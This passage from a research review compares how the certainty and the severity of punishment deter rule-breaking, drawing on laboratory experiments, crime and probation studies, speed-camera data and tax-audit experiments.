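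In 16 periods, complying cost more than the expected fine, so a risk-neutral student would have broken the rule. Friesen compared ten pairs of policies from these periods, each pair with the same compliance cost and expected fine. In six pairs, compliance was significantly lower under the policy with more frequent inspections and smaller fines. Compliance did not differ significantly in two pairs and was higher under that policy in the other two, significantly so in only one. After adjusting for personal characteristics, Friesen estimated that each extra percentage point of inspection probability, with the fine reduced to keep the expected fine the same, lowered the probability of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point.

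Severity did deter more, and Becker's model explains why. Friesen first asked students to choose between pairs of lotteries, and 83% of them were risk-averse. A risk-averse person would pay more to avoid a rare large fine than a frequent small one with the same expected value. For example, someone with an income of 20 whose utility is the square root of money would pay up to about 4.06 to avoid an 80% chance of losing 5, but up to 7.20 to avoid a 20% chance of losing 20. The expected fine is 4 in both cases. If complying cost 5, this person would comply under the rare large fine and break the rule under the frequent small one. The person weighs both probabilities correctly, and would pay more to avoid the rare fine only because losing the entire income reduces utility so much. Consistent with this explanation, students who chose more of the safe lotteries complied more often.

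The same theory predicts little difference when the expected fine exceeds the compliance cost, since risk-averse and risk-neutral people should then comply under either policy. Ten of Friesen's periods met this condition. Of the six comparisons, four showed no significant difference, one favoured more frequent inspections and one favoured larger fines. This limits her policy conclusion that regulators should concentrate on severity. To deter risk-neutral people, an authority has to set the expected fine above the gain from a violation, and in that range the students responded about equally to both policies.

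The difference between description and experience may explain why Friesen and Teodorescu's group disagree. Teodorescu and colleagues argue that experiments favouring severe punishment typically describe a single decision, whereas people usually learn about enforcement by living under it. Friesen's students made 30 decisions, but the odds kept changing, so they could not use what happened in one period to judge the risk in the next. The experiment by Erev, Ert and colleagues supports this interpretation, because feedback alone shifted their participants in the direction it predicts.

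But Friesen's experiment differed in other ways. Breaking a business regulation may feel less personal than lying about a result. The stakes per decision also matter. Students earned an average of 30 Australian dollars, and the one compliance decision that counted could pay between 1 and 21 dollars. People may be cautious about a single choice of that size but much less cautious about a long series of small ones. The use of students is a less likely explanation, because some participants in the 2021 studies were students too. The cleanest test would give two groups the same cheating task at the same stakes and tell only one group the inspection rate, but none of the experiments here did this.

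Earlier experiments with stated odds don't all agree with Friesen. She cites work by Anderson and Stafford in which people who could leave others to pay for a shared good responded more to the severity of punishment than to its probability. In an emissions-trading experiment by Murphy and Stranlund, changing the probability of detection while keeping the expected fine constant didn't affect compliance. Nagin and Pogarsky found that certainty deterred students more than severity did, but Friesen doubts that their changes in probability and severity were equivalent. Stating the odds seems to make severity more effective in some settings but not in all.

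### Does a heavier fine suggest more inspections?

Authorities usually publish the fine but not the inspection rate. If people took a heavy fine as a sign that officials were watching closely, raising the fine would make punishment seem more likely as well as more severe. But people could equally take it as a sign that officials were trying to save money on inspections, as Becker recommended.

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested these possibilities with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth about 9 euros, from a donation to the German Red Cross. This potential offender knew the sanction for getting caught (100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points) but not how likely detection was. Another member had chosen a detection probability between 25% and 85%, and paid more for a higher one. Depending on the version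 of the experiment, the sanction was set by that same person, the third member or a random draw. Before deciding whether to take the money, potential offenders guessed the detection probability for each possible sanction and could earn a bonus for a correct guess.

When people chose the sanctions, enforcers combined heavier sanctions with more detection. On average, potential offenders didn't expect this. Their average estimate of the probability of detection was only 3 percentage points higher for the heaviest sanction than for the lightest when one person set both sanctions and detection, and 2.5 points higher when two people did. With random sanctions, it was 5 points lower. These averages hide disagreement among potential offenders, 34% of whom expected more detection with heavier sanctions and 33% of whom expected less.

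Heavier sanctions still made people less likely to take the money. Friehe and colleagues' estimates imply that, among people who expected a low chance of detection in the version with two separate enforcers, about 74% would take the money at a sanction of 100, compared with 32% at 1,300 and 39% at 1,900. This is unsurprising, because taking the money at a sanction of 100 was profitable on average even with an 85% chance of detection, while at 1,900 it became unprofitable once that chance exceeded 44%.

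This result is compatible with the advantage of frequent inspections, since Friehe and colleagues didn't hold the expected fine constant and never used a detection probability below 25%. It helps explain why announcing a large fine may achieve less than an authority hopes, because on average the announcement doesn't make people think they are more likely to be caught, even if it can make getting caught look more expensive.

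### Gentle rule enforcement

If experience makes people disregard rare penalties, an authority might do better to respond mildly to nearly every violation. Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, worked out how this could succeed even when the authority can punish only M of N potential violators. Obeying the rule costs C, and the fine F is only slightly larger. If everyone breaks the rule and the authority picks violators at random, each person's chance of punishment is M/N, which may be too low to deter anybody. If the authority instead announces that it will fine the first M violators, nobody wants to go first. In the simplest version of the game, where people act in turn and see what others do, nobody therefore breaks the rule.

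Erev and colleagues tested this idea with 80 students in groups of four. In each of 200 rounds, each student pressed one of two unmarked buttons. The "obey" button always paid 1 point. The "violate" button paid 3 points, or nothing if the violation was punished. In one condition, exactly one violator per round was punished. In the other, the group's first 200 violations were all punished. Students did not know these rules at the start and learned only from their own payoffs. They chose "violate" 67% of the time when punishments were spread evenly over the rounds, but 8% of the time when punishments came first. Groups in the second condition also received fewer punishments, an average of 56 compared with more than 190 in the first.

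This large effect is not evidence of underweighting, because violating was often the sensible choice under the first policy. With two violators in a round, each had a 1 in 2 chance of punishment and earned 1.5 points on average, more than the 1 point for obeying. With four violators, the average rose to 2.25. The experiment shows that early and certain punishment can prevent a group from reaching the point where having several violators lowers each one's chance of punishment.

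A simulation in the same work comes closer to a test of certainty against severity. Each simulated learner valued an option by

V = w · (average of all past payoffs) + (1 − w) · (average of a sample of past payoffs),

where w is the weight on the full history. The sample always included the latest outcome. Violating saved 2 points, and Erev and colleagues kept the expected fine at 3 by raising the fine whenever they lowered the chance of detection. The table gives the results for the policy of punishing the first violations.

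| Chance of detecting a violation | Fine | Share of choices that were violations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 11% |
| 70% | 4.3 | 16% |
| 30% | 10 | 29% |
| 10% | 30 | 54% |

A risk-neutral person with full information would never violate under any of these policies. The learners in the bottom row kept violating because most of their violations turned out well, not because the enforcer ran out of punishments. At their rate, four learners would have committed about 430 violations in 200 rounds and received about 43 punishments, well below the limit of 200.

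Gentle enforcement also needs enough punishments at the start. When the enforcer could detect every violation but had only 20 punishments for the whole simulation, learners violated on 83% of choices, because the punishments ran out before the learners stopped violating. With 60 punishments, the rate was 32%. Gentle enforcement is therefore unsuitable for offences that are hard to detect. Erev and colleagues suggest that economists overlooked it because they were thinking of problems such as tax evasion, where monitoring is so expensive that no authority can credibly promise to punish every early violation.

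The researchers also tried this approach in university exams. Severe penalties for cheating require evidence and appeals, so they come late, if at all, whereas a warning can be immediate. Proctors normally drew a map of the students' seats at the start of an exam, which supported severe penalties later but distracted them from watching the room. Seven courses held their exams in two rooms each. In one randomly chosen room per course, the researchers asked proctors to draw the map 50 minutes into the exam instead, expecting them to use the free time for stern looks and quiet warnings. Erev and Marx describe another mild punishment, moving a student who seems to be looking around to the front row, which takes up about a minute of the student's time.

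Students in the rooms with the later map reported less cheating in all seven courses. If the change had no effect, a result this consistent would occur less than 1% of the time. However, the students were estimating how much cheating had taken place, and the researchers didn't count cheating or warnings. The change might also have worked because proctors looked up more often, which discouraged cheating without anyone being punished.

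*Big Data without Big Brothers* (Erev, Hreib and Teodorescu, 2024) extends the proposal to technology. Their model is the seat-belt alarm, which responds immediately to a small violation and stops when the driver buckles up. They argue that most serious violations begin with minor ones, and that a device can detect and interrupt the minor ones without collecting personal data. The penalty is only an annoying noise, but a driver can't make many unbelted trips without hearing it.

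Evidence from workplaces offers some support for frequent inspection. *Regulation enforcement*, an analysis of mining data from 2004 to 2009, reports that higher penalties for safety violations didn't improve safety while inspection rates stayed the same. When inspections increased under those higher penalties, accidents fell significantly. This suggests that raising fines may have little effect until inspections are frequent enough. But the increase in inspections also raised the expected penalty, so this is not a comparison of equivalent policies. The penalties were also not small, which leaves open whether small fines would have worked as well.

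### Small stakes, short sessions and ordinary people

The fines in these experiments were small. Friesen's students all left with at least 19.50 Australian dollars, and Friehe and colleagues paid participants between 5.90 and 27.60 euros. A rare fine large enough to take someone's home might frighten people in a way that losing part of an experimental payment does not. Becker's proposal depends on very large fines, so the experiments test only a mild version of it.

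The cheating experiments also provide little evidence about very rare penalties. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fine, most people would finish a session of 200 violations without one, so the experiment would mostly measure how people behave before their first fine. Outside the laboratory, a driver may break the same rule for decades, with more chances to be fined but also more time between fines. People also hear about other people's fines. In simulations by Erev and colleagues, learning from others made gentle enforcement more effective when detection was likely enough, but short sessions with private feedback can't show how much this matters in practice.

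Teodorescu and colleagues recommend more frequent inspections specifically for recurring violations by people who are not criminals. Criminals might respond differently, and Friesen describes an experiment by Block and Gerety that compared prisoners with students. The students responded more to larger fines, as Friesen's own students did, while the prisoners responded more to a higher probability of detection. A greater taste for risk among prisoners would explain this, but Block and Gerety found no difference in attitudes to risk when they measured them with hypothetical choices.

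## Why certainty of punishment deters crime more than severity

The prisoners in Block and Gerety's experiment responded more to the probability of detection than to the size of the fine, and criminologists have long believed the same of offenders in general. In the eighteenth century, the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a harsher one that people can hope to escape. A tendency to underweight rare penalties would explain why certainty matters more, but there are several other possible explanations, some of which involve no misjudgement.

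### Getting caught and getting sentenced

Punishment requires several things to happen in a row. The police have to catch the offender, a prosecutor has to bring charges, a court has to convict, and a judge has to impose a penalty. The certainty of punishment is therefore a product:

p = P(caught) · P(charged | caught) · P(convicted | charged) · P(punished | convicted).

In Becker's model only the product matters, so a law that makes prison compulsory after a conviction should deter as well as a police force that catches proportionally more offenders. But in *Deterrence*, which draws on his 2013 review of the field, the criminologist Daniel Nagin explains that almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of getting caught. He therefore narrows Beccaria's principle to the claim that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. This research does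 not show whether compulsory prison terms deter anyone.

Economists express the effect of police as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime when police numbers rise by 1%. *The Effect of Police on Crime* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2013) used data on US cities from 1960 to 2010 and estimated an elasticity of about −0.5 for crimes weighted by their cost, so 10% more police would reduce that cost by about 5%. *Certainty as a foundation for justice* (Hahn, 2025) reports that 10% more police reduces crime by 5% to 10%, while a 10% increase in imprisonment reduces it by only 1% to 2%.

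The evidence that police presence reduces crime is fairly firm, because some changes in policing happened for reasons unrelated to the crime rate. Nagin describes how street crimes such as robbery rose sharply after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944. Fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, changed less. In Washington, D.C., police presence around the Mall seems to have risen by about half during terrorism alerts in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, researchers roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

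Severity is harder to study because places with more crime may adopt harsher sentences. Nagin singles out five studies of the threat of imprisonment as convincing.

| Threat | Setting | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Short jail term for not paying a court-ordered fine | Randomised field trial | Substantially more people paid |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony | California | About 20% fewer arrests |
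| Longer federal prison terms for gun crimes | Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from the age of 18 | Crime records in Florida | Very small drop, far from significant |
| Adult courts from the age of majority | National survey of young men | No convincing effect |

The Californian study compared people who already had two serious convictions with people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. The 20% difference between the groups required the threat of a sentence of decades. Nagin concludes that lengthening a short sentence can deter crime, but that the effect flattens out, so lengthening an already long one does little.

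Some evidence does suggest that severity deters crime. An Italian pardon released prisoners early, but those who reoffended would have to serve the rest of their original sentences. Each 10% increase in the threatened sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions, an elasticity of −0.74. However, a review by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving points out that prisoners with less time left to serve had also spent longer in overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend. City Journal's *Why Incarceration Matters* cites studies by the US Sentencing Commission that link longer sentences to less reoffending. Those studies follow people after they have served their time, so they don't show how the threat of a longer sentence affects anyone else.

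Reviews of the wider literature find stronger evidence for the deterrent effect of certainty than for that of severity. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) report considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Rupp's meta-analysis of 700 studies, summarised by Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2016) in *What Deters Crime*, also found that the probability of legal sanctions deters crime more than their severity does.

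None of these figures compares economically equivalent policies. Ten per cent more police may raise the chance of arrest by more or less than 10%, and the prison population depends on both how many people go to prison and how long they stay. A fair comparison would hold the expected sentence constant while trading certainty against severity, as Durlauf and Nagin do in a theoretical analysis. A prison system that is already full faces the same constraint. If it has C years of cell space for N crimes, the expected sentence per crime can't exceed C/N, so doubling every sentence halves the share of crimes it can punish with prison.

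Separating certainty from severity may also be a mistake. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that every punishment has some severity and some delay, and that severity may have little effect when certainty is low. Becker's formula already implies the point about low certainty, because each extra unit of fine adds only p, the probability of punishment, to the expected fine. If an offender faces a 1 in 20 chance of prison, adding a year to the prison term adds about 18 days to the expected sentence.

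### What offenders would learn from their own record

The sampling explanation starts from how rarely an offender's crimes lead to arrest. The Pathways to Desistance study followed 1,354 young people from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after courts had found them guilty, mostly of felonies. In *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) report that those on probation reported committing about 8.3 offences a year and had 0.63 new arrests, while those sent to an institution reported 10.9 offences and had 1.2 arrests. These averages imply roughly one arrest for every 13 offences in the probation group and one for every 9 in the institution group.

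At such rates, most samples of five past offences contain no arrest, so a longer sentence doesn't change what an offender concludes from them. A novice has no offences to recall and must rely on warnings, news and other people's stories, which are closer to descriptions than to experience. If people overweight rare arrests they have only heard about and underweight those they know from experience, novices should fear arrest more than experienced offenders do. An offender's perceived risk should fall with each unpunished offence and rise after an arrest. As with inspections, increasing the chance of arrest should deter most where arrest is rare.

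The predictions about perceived risk apply to good learners as well as biased ones, though. Anybody who is unsure of the risk should lower their estimate after getting away with a crime and raise it after an arrest. The two kinds of learner differ once they have committed many offences. A person who recalls only the last five offences reacts to an arrest as strongly after a hundred offences as after five, whereas a person who uses the whole record hardly reacts by then.

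### How an arrest changes perceived risk

Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, measured these revisions in the Pathways data. In Bayesian learning, people combine what they already believe with new evidence. Here the evidence is the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes that the person reports, and a simplified version of the rule is

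new estimate = (1 − w) · old estimate + w · (arrests / crimes),

where w is the weight on recent experience. For someone who committed one crime, an arrest changes the ratio from 0 to 1 and so raises the new estimate by w, compared with getting away with it. Anwar and Loughran found a difference of 6.3%, or w = 0.063 if the figure means percentage points. With one arrest in ten crimes, the ratio is only 0.1 and the difference is about 0.6%.

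The changes go in the predicted direction, and Loughran and colleagues confirm that perceived risk fell when offenders got away with a crime. But the changes are small. Someone who judged the risk from their last five offences would raise their estimate by 20 percentage points when one of those five led to an arrest. A weight of 0.063 on a single crime is consistent with the old belief counting as much as about 15 earlier offences. On average, these offenders seem to revise their beliefs less than they would if they relied on small samples.

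Experienced offenders also responded less to an arrest than novices did, as we would expect if they draw on their whole record. Loughran and colleagues suggest that some veterans are so sure of their own arrest rate that another arrest doesn't change their estimate. This is hard to explain if the latest few outcomes dominate, but it is consistent with the simpler idea that offenders learn from experience that arrest is rarer than they had feared.

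The comparison between frequent and occasional offenders points the same way but is hard to interpret. Across the three groups in the Pathways data, those who offended more thought detection less likely. Frequent offenders may have learned from experience that the risk was low. Alternatively, people who already thought the risk was low may have offended more, or skilled offenders may have known that the police rarely caught them. The gaps between the groups had not narrowed after 36 months, which suggests that something other than recent experience sustained them.

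Answers about perceived risk have a more basic limitation as a test of underweighting, because they don't show how much weight people give a risk when they choose. Barron and Yechiam's participants overestimated how often the loss would occur and still gambled as if it were unlikely. Offenders might likewise give reasonable estimates of the risk but ignore it when they act. The offenders raised their estimates after an arrest, whereas the laboratory participants thought a loss less likely straight after one. The participants had watched a long run of outcomes and may have expected losses to be spaced out, while an offender with few arrests still has a lot to learn from the next one.

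### Risks too small to matter

Loughran and colleagues also looked at how offending varied with perceived risk, and the sampling explanation fits these results least well. Among offenders who put the chance of getting caught below 30%, those who thought it higher were no less likely to offend. Between 30% and 90%, offending declined steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90% it fell faster. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites an earlier review that also puts the threshold at around 30%. If extra certainty mattered most where arrest is rare, offending should have declined most steeply where perceived risk was lowest.

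Sampling can also produce a threshold, but only if the gain from a crime is large enough relative to the loss from an arrest. Suppose the loss is twice the gain. Someone who recalls five offences will then stop only if at least three of them led to an arrest. Raising the chance of arrest from 10% to 20% reduces offending from 99% to 94% of occasions, while raising it from 50% to 60% reduces offending from 50% to 32%. But sampling is not needed to explain this threshold, because a risk-neutral offender who knew the odds would also be undeterred by any risk below 50%.

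Among offenders who thought the risk was low, those who were less sure of their estimate were more deterred from crimes that bring in money. Loughran and colleagues infer that police could deter more crime with the same resources by making patrols unpredictable. The result is compatible with sampling, since a vague threat might worry people until experience gives them a precise, low estimate. It is also an example of ambiguity aversion, a general dislike of unknown odds.

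### Other reasons for the same pattern

Becker's own explanation was that offenders like risk. In his model, raising p by 1% reduces the expected utility of a crime by 1% of p[U(Y) − U(Y − F)]. Raising F by 1% reduces it by about 1% of pF · U′(Y − F), where U′ is the slope of the utility function. Certainty therefore matters more than severity when

[U(Y) − U(Y − F)] / F > U′(Y − F).

The left side is the average slope between the offender's income after a fine and the income without one. It exceeds the slope at the lower income if the offender likes risk, meaning that each extra unit of money is worth more to them than the one before. Such an offender weighs the odds correctly and enjoys the gamble. Researchers could distinguish this from sampling by telling offenders the odds before they choose. Offenders who like risk should prefer a rare large penalty from the start, while those who rely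 on small samples should come to prefer it only after a run of unpunished choices. Block and Gerety's prisoners showed no special liking for risk in hypothetical choices, which is weak evidence against Becker's explanation.

Prison sentences are also served over time, and an offender may care little about the distant years. If each year in prison counts for 80% as much as the one before, a five-year sentence is 3.4 times as bad as a one-year sentence, and a ten-year sentence is 4.5 times as bad. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten then makes it only a third worse, while doubling the chance of prison doubles the expected penalty. This fits the flattening that Nagin describes and the effect of short jail terms on people with unpaid fines. The difference would disappear for a fine paid at once. The cheating experiments used money and were short, and frequent small fines still worked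 better, so discounting can't explain every advantage of certainty. It could still explain much of the weak response to long prison terms.

Severe sentences may fail to deter crime because offenders don't know about them. Nagin's five studies include a partial test of this. When young men reached the age of majority, their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points. They had noticed some of the change in the law, but there was no convincing change in what they did. A cleaner test would be to tell randomly chosen offenders what sentences they face and follow them long enough for them to gain experience of their own. If ignorance is the problem, the information should make severe sentences deter crime, but if offenders rely on small samples, any effect should fade as unpunished crimes accumulate. Teodorescu and colleagues' participants knew the size of the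 fine and still responded more to frequent fines, but an experimental fine is much easier to understand than a criminal code.

An arrest may also be a punishment in itself, because someone can lose a job or their family's respect whatever the court later decides. If the arrest does harm A and the sentence does harm S, the expected harm to the offender is roughly p(A + S), where p is the chance of arrest. With A = 6 and S = 4, doubling the chance of arrest doubles the expected harm, while doubling the sentence raises it by only 40%. Risk-neutral people who knew all the odds would therefore respond more to certainty. Nagin calls this effect "fear of arrest", and it explains well why the evidence for certainty concerns arrest and not the later stages of the process.

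Some evidence suggests that these informal consequences matter. Loughran and colleagues cite research in Milwaukee in which arrest for domestic violence reduced later violence by offenders who were married and employed but increased it among those who were neither. Researchers could separate fear of arrest from sampling by comparing people who have a lot to lose from an arrest with people who have very little. If offenders rely on small samples, certainty should deter more than severity in both groups. If that advantage disappears among people with little to lose, it came from the arrest itself.

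### When enforcers run out of punishments

The policy researcher Mark Kleiman, with Beau Kilmer, modelled crime when the authorities can carry out only a limited number of punishments. As in gentle rule enforcement, each offender's risk falls as more people offend. Suppose 100 people each gain 1 from an offence, a punishment means a loss of 4, and the authorities can punish 20 people. If all 100 offend, each faces a 20% chance of punishment and an expected loss of 0.8, which is less than the gain, so they keep offending. If only 50 offend, the chance is 40% and the expected loss is 1.6, so they stop. The same capacity to punish can therefore lead to a lot of crime or very little, depending on how many people offend at the start.

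In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), Kleiman writes that a temporary increase in enforcement can reduce crime permanently, and that greater capacity to punish can reduce both punishment and crime. In his example, raising capacity to 30 punishments makes the expected penalty 1.2 even when everyone offends. As people start to give up crime, the risk to the remaining offenders grows, and soon 20 punishments are more than enough.

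A harsher punishment could also tip the town into low crime. If the penalty rose from 4 to 6, the expected penalty would again be 1.2. Greater severity fails to have this effect only when it uses up capacity, as Hahn says long prison terms do. If a punishment that is 50% harsher takes up 50% more capacity, the authorities can punish only 13 people, and the expected penalty falls back to about 0.8. In that case, certainty has the advantage because capacity is limited. An experiment that fixed each person's chance of punishment, regardless of what others did, would remove this feedback and leave any effect of sampling in place.

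### Frequent mild sanctions on probation

Probation in the United States often resembles the policy of rare large fines. According to the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys, routine drug tests are too infrequent, the results come back too slowly, and most violations have no consequence. When a sanction does come, it can mean months or years in prison. Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) programme instead gave probationers a clear warning, tested them often and at random, and jailed them for a few days after a violation.

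*Managing Drug Involved Probationers With Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) evaluated HOPE partly through a randomised trial. HOPE probationers failed far fewer drug tests and skipped far fewer appointments than people on ordinary probation, and significantly fewer of them were arrested in the follow-up period. Both groups spent about the same number of days in jail for probation violations, though HOPE probationers had more and shorter stays. HOPE probationers spent about a third as many days in prison. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, reports that courts sentenced HOPE probationers to an average of 138 days of incarceration in the year of the trial, against 267 for the comparison group.

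A larger trial did not reproduce the most important of these gains. Researchers assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to a version of HOPE or to ordinary probation. The figures below come from the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018).

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
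| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Failed to pay fees and fines | 11% | 18% |
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

The differences in the last three rows were not significant. Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, note that a trial in Delaware also found similar arrest rates. More HOPE probationers had at least one recorded violation (89% against 82%), but this may be because closer monitoring uncovered more violations. CrimeSolutions, a government website that rates such programmes, reports that HOPE probationers had significantly lower odds of a positive drug test.

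The pattern of results counts less against certainty than the headline result suggests. HOPE made punishment more certain for drug use and missed appointments, and probationers did better on both. It did not make the police more likely to solve a burglary, and arrests for new crimes hardly changed. This would make sense if people learned the risk of each kind of violation separately. Anwar and Loughran found some support for this. An arrest for an aggressive crime may have raised the perceived risk of aggressive crimes slightly more than the perceived risk of crimes for money. But the designers of HOPE had hoped that less drug use would lead to less crime, and it did not in these four places.

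Neither trial can show whether sampling explains the results. HOPE changed the certainty, speed and severity of sanctions together, and the warning described the new policy before anyone had experienced it. The expected penalty may have changed too. In Hawaii, HOPE probationers spent the same time in jail for fewer known violations, which suggests more jail per violation, but they spent much less time in prison. Frequent testing may also help people plan their lives or lead them to treatment. To test the sampling explanation, researchers would need to give everyone the same warning and the same expected penalty per violation, then vary only how often the penalty came and how large it was.

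### Deterrence without a sample

People who have never committed a crime have no sample of their own to rely on. Nagin thinks the police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", by being visible where someone might otherwise commit one. A would-be thief who sees a patrol car and walks on has learned about the risk from seeing the car, without any arrest or recorded crime. This kind of deterrence would therefore work even on a person who remembered everything and weighed it perfectly.

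Many people hardly consider the risk of punishment. Mann and colleagues asked 1,100 people in five countries how likely they were to commit seven minor offences, such as parking illegally or evading tax, and what consequences they expected. Expected guilt had the strongest deterrent effect in every country. Legal penalties had a weaker and more variable effect, strongest among people who expected little guilt. Tyler describes the effect of perceived certainty as real but weak, and cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He argues that believing an authority has a right to be obeyed does more to keep people within the law. These findings rely largely on self-reports, but they limit how much behaviour any theory of punishment can explain.

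Tyler also says that deterrence depends heavily on the public's tendency to overestimate the risk of getting caught. He cites a study by Ross in which publicity about a crackdown on drunk driving reduced the offence at first, but drunk driving returned to its earlier level as people discovered that the real risk was still low. This resembles the shift from description to experience in the laboratory. But people would behave the same way whether they had begun to underweight the risk or had only corrected an exaggerated estimate of it.

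Sampling is a better explanation for the weak effect of severity than for the strong effect of police. Most of Nagin's evidence on severity comes from people already known to the courts, who have the experience the theory requires. They may well disregard longer sentences because most of the crimes they remember went unpunished, though discounting of the future and the consequences of arrest itself could produce the same indifference. The best evidence on police concerns a visible presence that prevents crimes, so sampling can explain less of that effect. No study has yet measured how much sampling contributes to either effect.

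## How drivers and taxpayers respond to being caught

Researchers who study crime usually learn what offenders do after a punishment only if the police arrest them again. Speed cameras, by contrast, measure every passing car, including those that obey the limit, and tax offices receive returns from both audited and unaudited taxpayers. With these records, researchers can measure how much a penalty changes behaviour and how long the change lasts.

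### Speeding tickets in a Czech town

Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied Ricany, a commuter town outside Prague that installed automatic cameras on five roads in 2014. The cameras measured each car's average speed over several hundred metres. Over four years they recorded 26 million rides by more than 1.3 million cars, which let Dušek and Traxler follow the same cars before and after a ticket.

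The police sent a ticket only if a car was at least 14 km/h over the limit, and they never published this threshold. The fine was 900 Czech crowns (about $40), rising to 1,900 crowns at 23 km/h over the limit. A ticket didn't increase the fine for the next offence, add penalty points or affect the owner's insurance. In Becker's model, a driver who already knew the odds would therefore have no reason to slow down after getting a ticket.

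The two cutoffs let researchers separate the effect of a ticket from the effect of a larger fine. A car that reached 13.9 km/h over the limit and one that reached 14.1 probably had similar drivers, but only the second got a ticket. Dušek and Traxler recorded each car's highest speed over four months, then compared how cars just above and just below the ticket cutoff were driven in a later four-month period. A ticket reduced the share of rides above the speed limit by about a third, from roughly 30% to 20%. The share of rides fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%, from 0.7% to 0.2%. Drivers used the roads as often as before, so these drops didn't come from avoiding the cameras.

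At the second cutoff, where the fine more than doubled, Dušek and Traxler found no statistically significant extra effect on the average car. In the Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, Traxler goes further, saying that the amount of the fine is not important for the change in behaviour. The data are less conclusive, because only about 16,000 cars were close enough to the second cutoff to use, compared with 225,000 at the first, and the estimates all suggested a slightly larger effect from the higher fine. In light traffic, when drivers could choose their speed freely, the higher fine reduced speeding by a further 8 percentage points, though this estimate was only weakly significant.

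Two years after the first ticket, drivers had not begun to return to their old speeds. This is hard to explain if they judged the risk from their last few violations. Ticketed cars still broke the limit on about one ride in five, and only about 1% of those rides were fast enough for another ticket. After 25 rides, a typical driver would have about five more recent violations to recall, nearly all of them unpunished. Yet when Dušek and Traxler counted rides instead of weeks, drivers were still slower 100 rides after the ticket. But the cameras remained visible and may have reminded drivers of the fine.

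Before the first ticket, drivers' speeding increased over successive rides, more like the behavior of people who learn from unpunished violations. Some of this increase may be due to selection, since drivers whose speeding happened to be increasing were the most likely to get a ticket.

### What drivers learned from a ticket

Dušek and Traxler found that after drivers got a speeding ticket, most of their new speeds were slightly below the legal limit. Rides between 7 and 14 km/h over the limit, which never led to a ticket, fell about as sharply as faster ones. Speeds did not cluster just below the ticketing threshold of 14 km/h over, as they would have if many drivers had responded to a ticket at 15 km/h over by trying 10. Dušek and Traxler call this response coarse updating, because drivers raised their estimate of the risk for all speeding at once.

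Drivers who slowed down this much had little chance to discover that the police tolerated minor speeding, an example of the hot stove effect. Coarse updating also helps explain why the larger fine added so little. If most drivers already stay below the limit after the smaller fine, a larger one has little speeding left to prevent.

Some drivers responded less, including those of the roughly 18% of ticketed cars that later received a second ticket. These cars reduced their speeding by only 3 to 6 percentage points in the ten weeks after the first ticket, and slowed down more after the second. Because they were selected for being ticketed again, the comparison can't show that their drivers learned differently, but it suggests that one penalty isn't enough for everyone.

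The tickets reduced speeding even though they arrived by post weeks after the offence. In a follow-up on the timing of tickets, Dušek and Traxler detected no robust effect of delay on speeding. This counts against the idea, central to programmes like HOPE, that a sanction has to come quickly to change behaviour. But a ticket identifies the offence it punishes, so the driver doesn't have to work out which trip led to the fine.

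### When the fine rises for everyone

A study of red lights seems to contradict the Czech result. In *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2004) used traffic data from a series of experiments in Israel and San Francisco and found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine increased. Younger drivers and people with older cars responded most. People with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights on average, but when the fine rose, their violations fell by the same percentage as other drivers'. This is evidence against the idea that criminals are less sensitive to the severity of a penalty, which Block and Gerety's experiment with prisoners suggested.

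Drivers on either side of the Czech cutoff faced the same schedule of fines for their next offence and differed only in how much they had just paid, so Dušek and Traxler tested whether paying a larger fine teaches people more. In Israel and San Francisco, by contrast, the fine for the next violation rose, so a driver could respond to news of the change without ever having received a ticket. The increase also raised the expected fine, so the result doesn't show whether severity deters as effectively as certainty.

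But it does rule out the idea that people ignore the size of a fine altogether. The person in the earlier example who recalled five violations would not have responded to the increase. Real drivers seem to combine their own experience with what they hear about penalties. They may also sometimes learn more from paying a larger fine. Dušek and Traxler cite work by Goncalves and Mello in which drivers who were let off with a lower speeding fine reoffended more often.

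### Evasion just after an audit

Laboratory experiments on tax seem at first to show that penalties increase evasion. In *Dynamic Behaviours in Tax Evasion*, Mittone had students in Trento, Italy, decide how much tax to pay in each of 60 rounds. The students knew the probability of an audit, which ranged from 6% to 15% in most versions. Evasion almost always increased immediately after an audit. Mittone called this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in craters, believing that a bomb would not fall in the same place twice.

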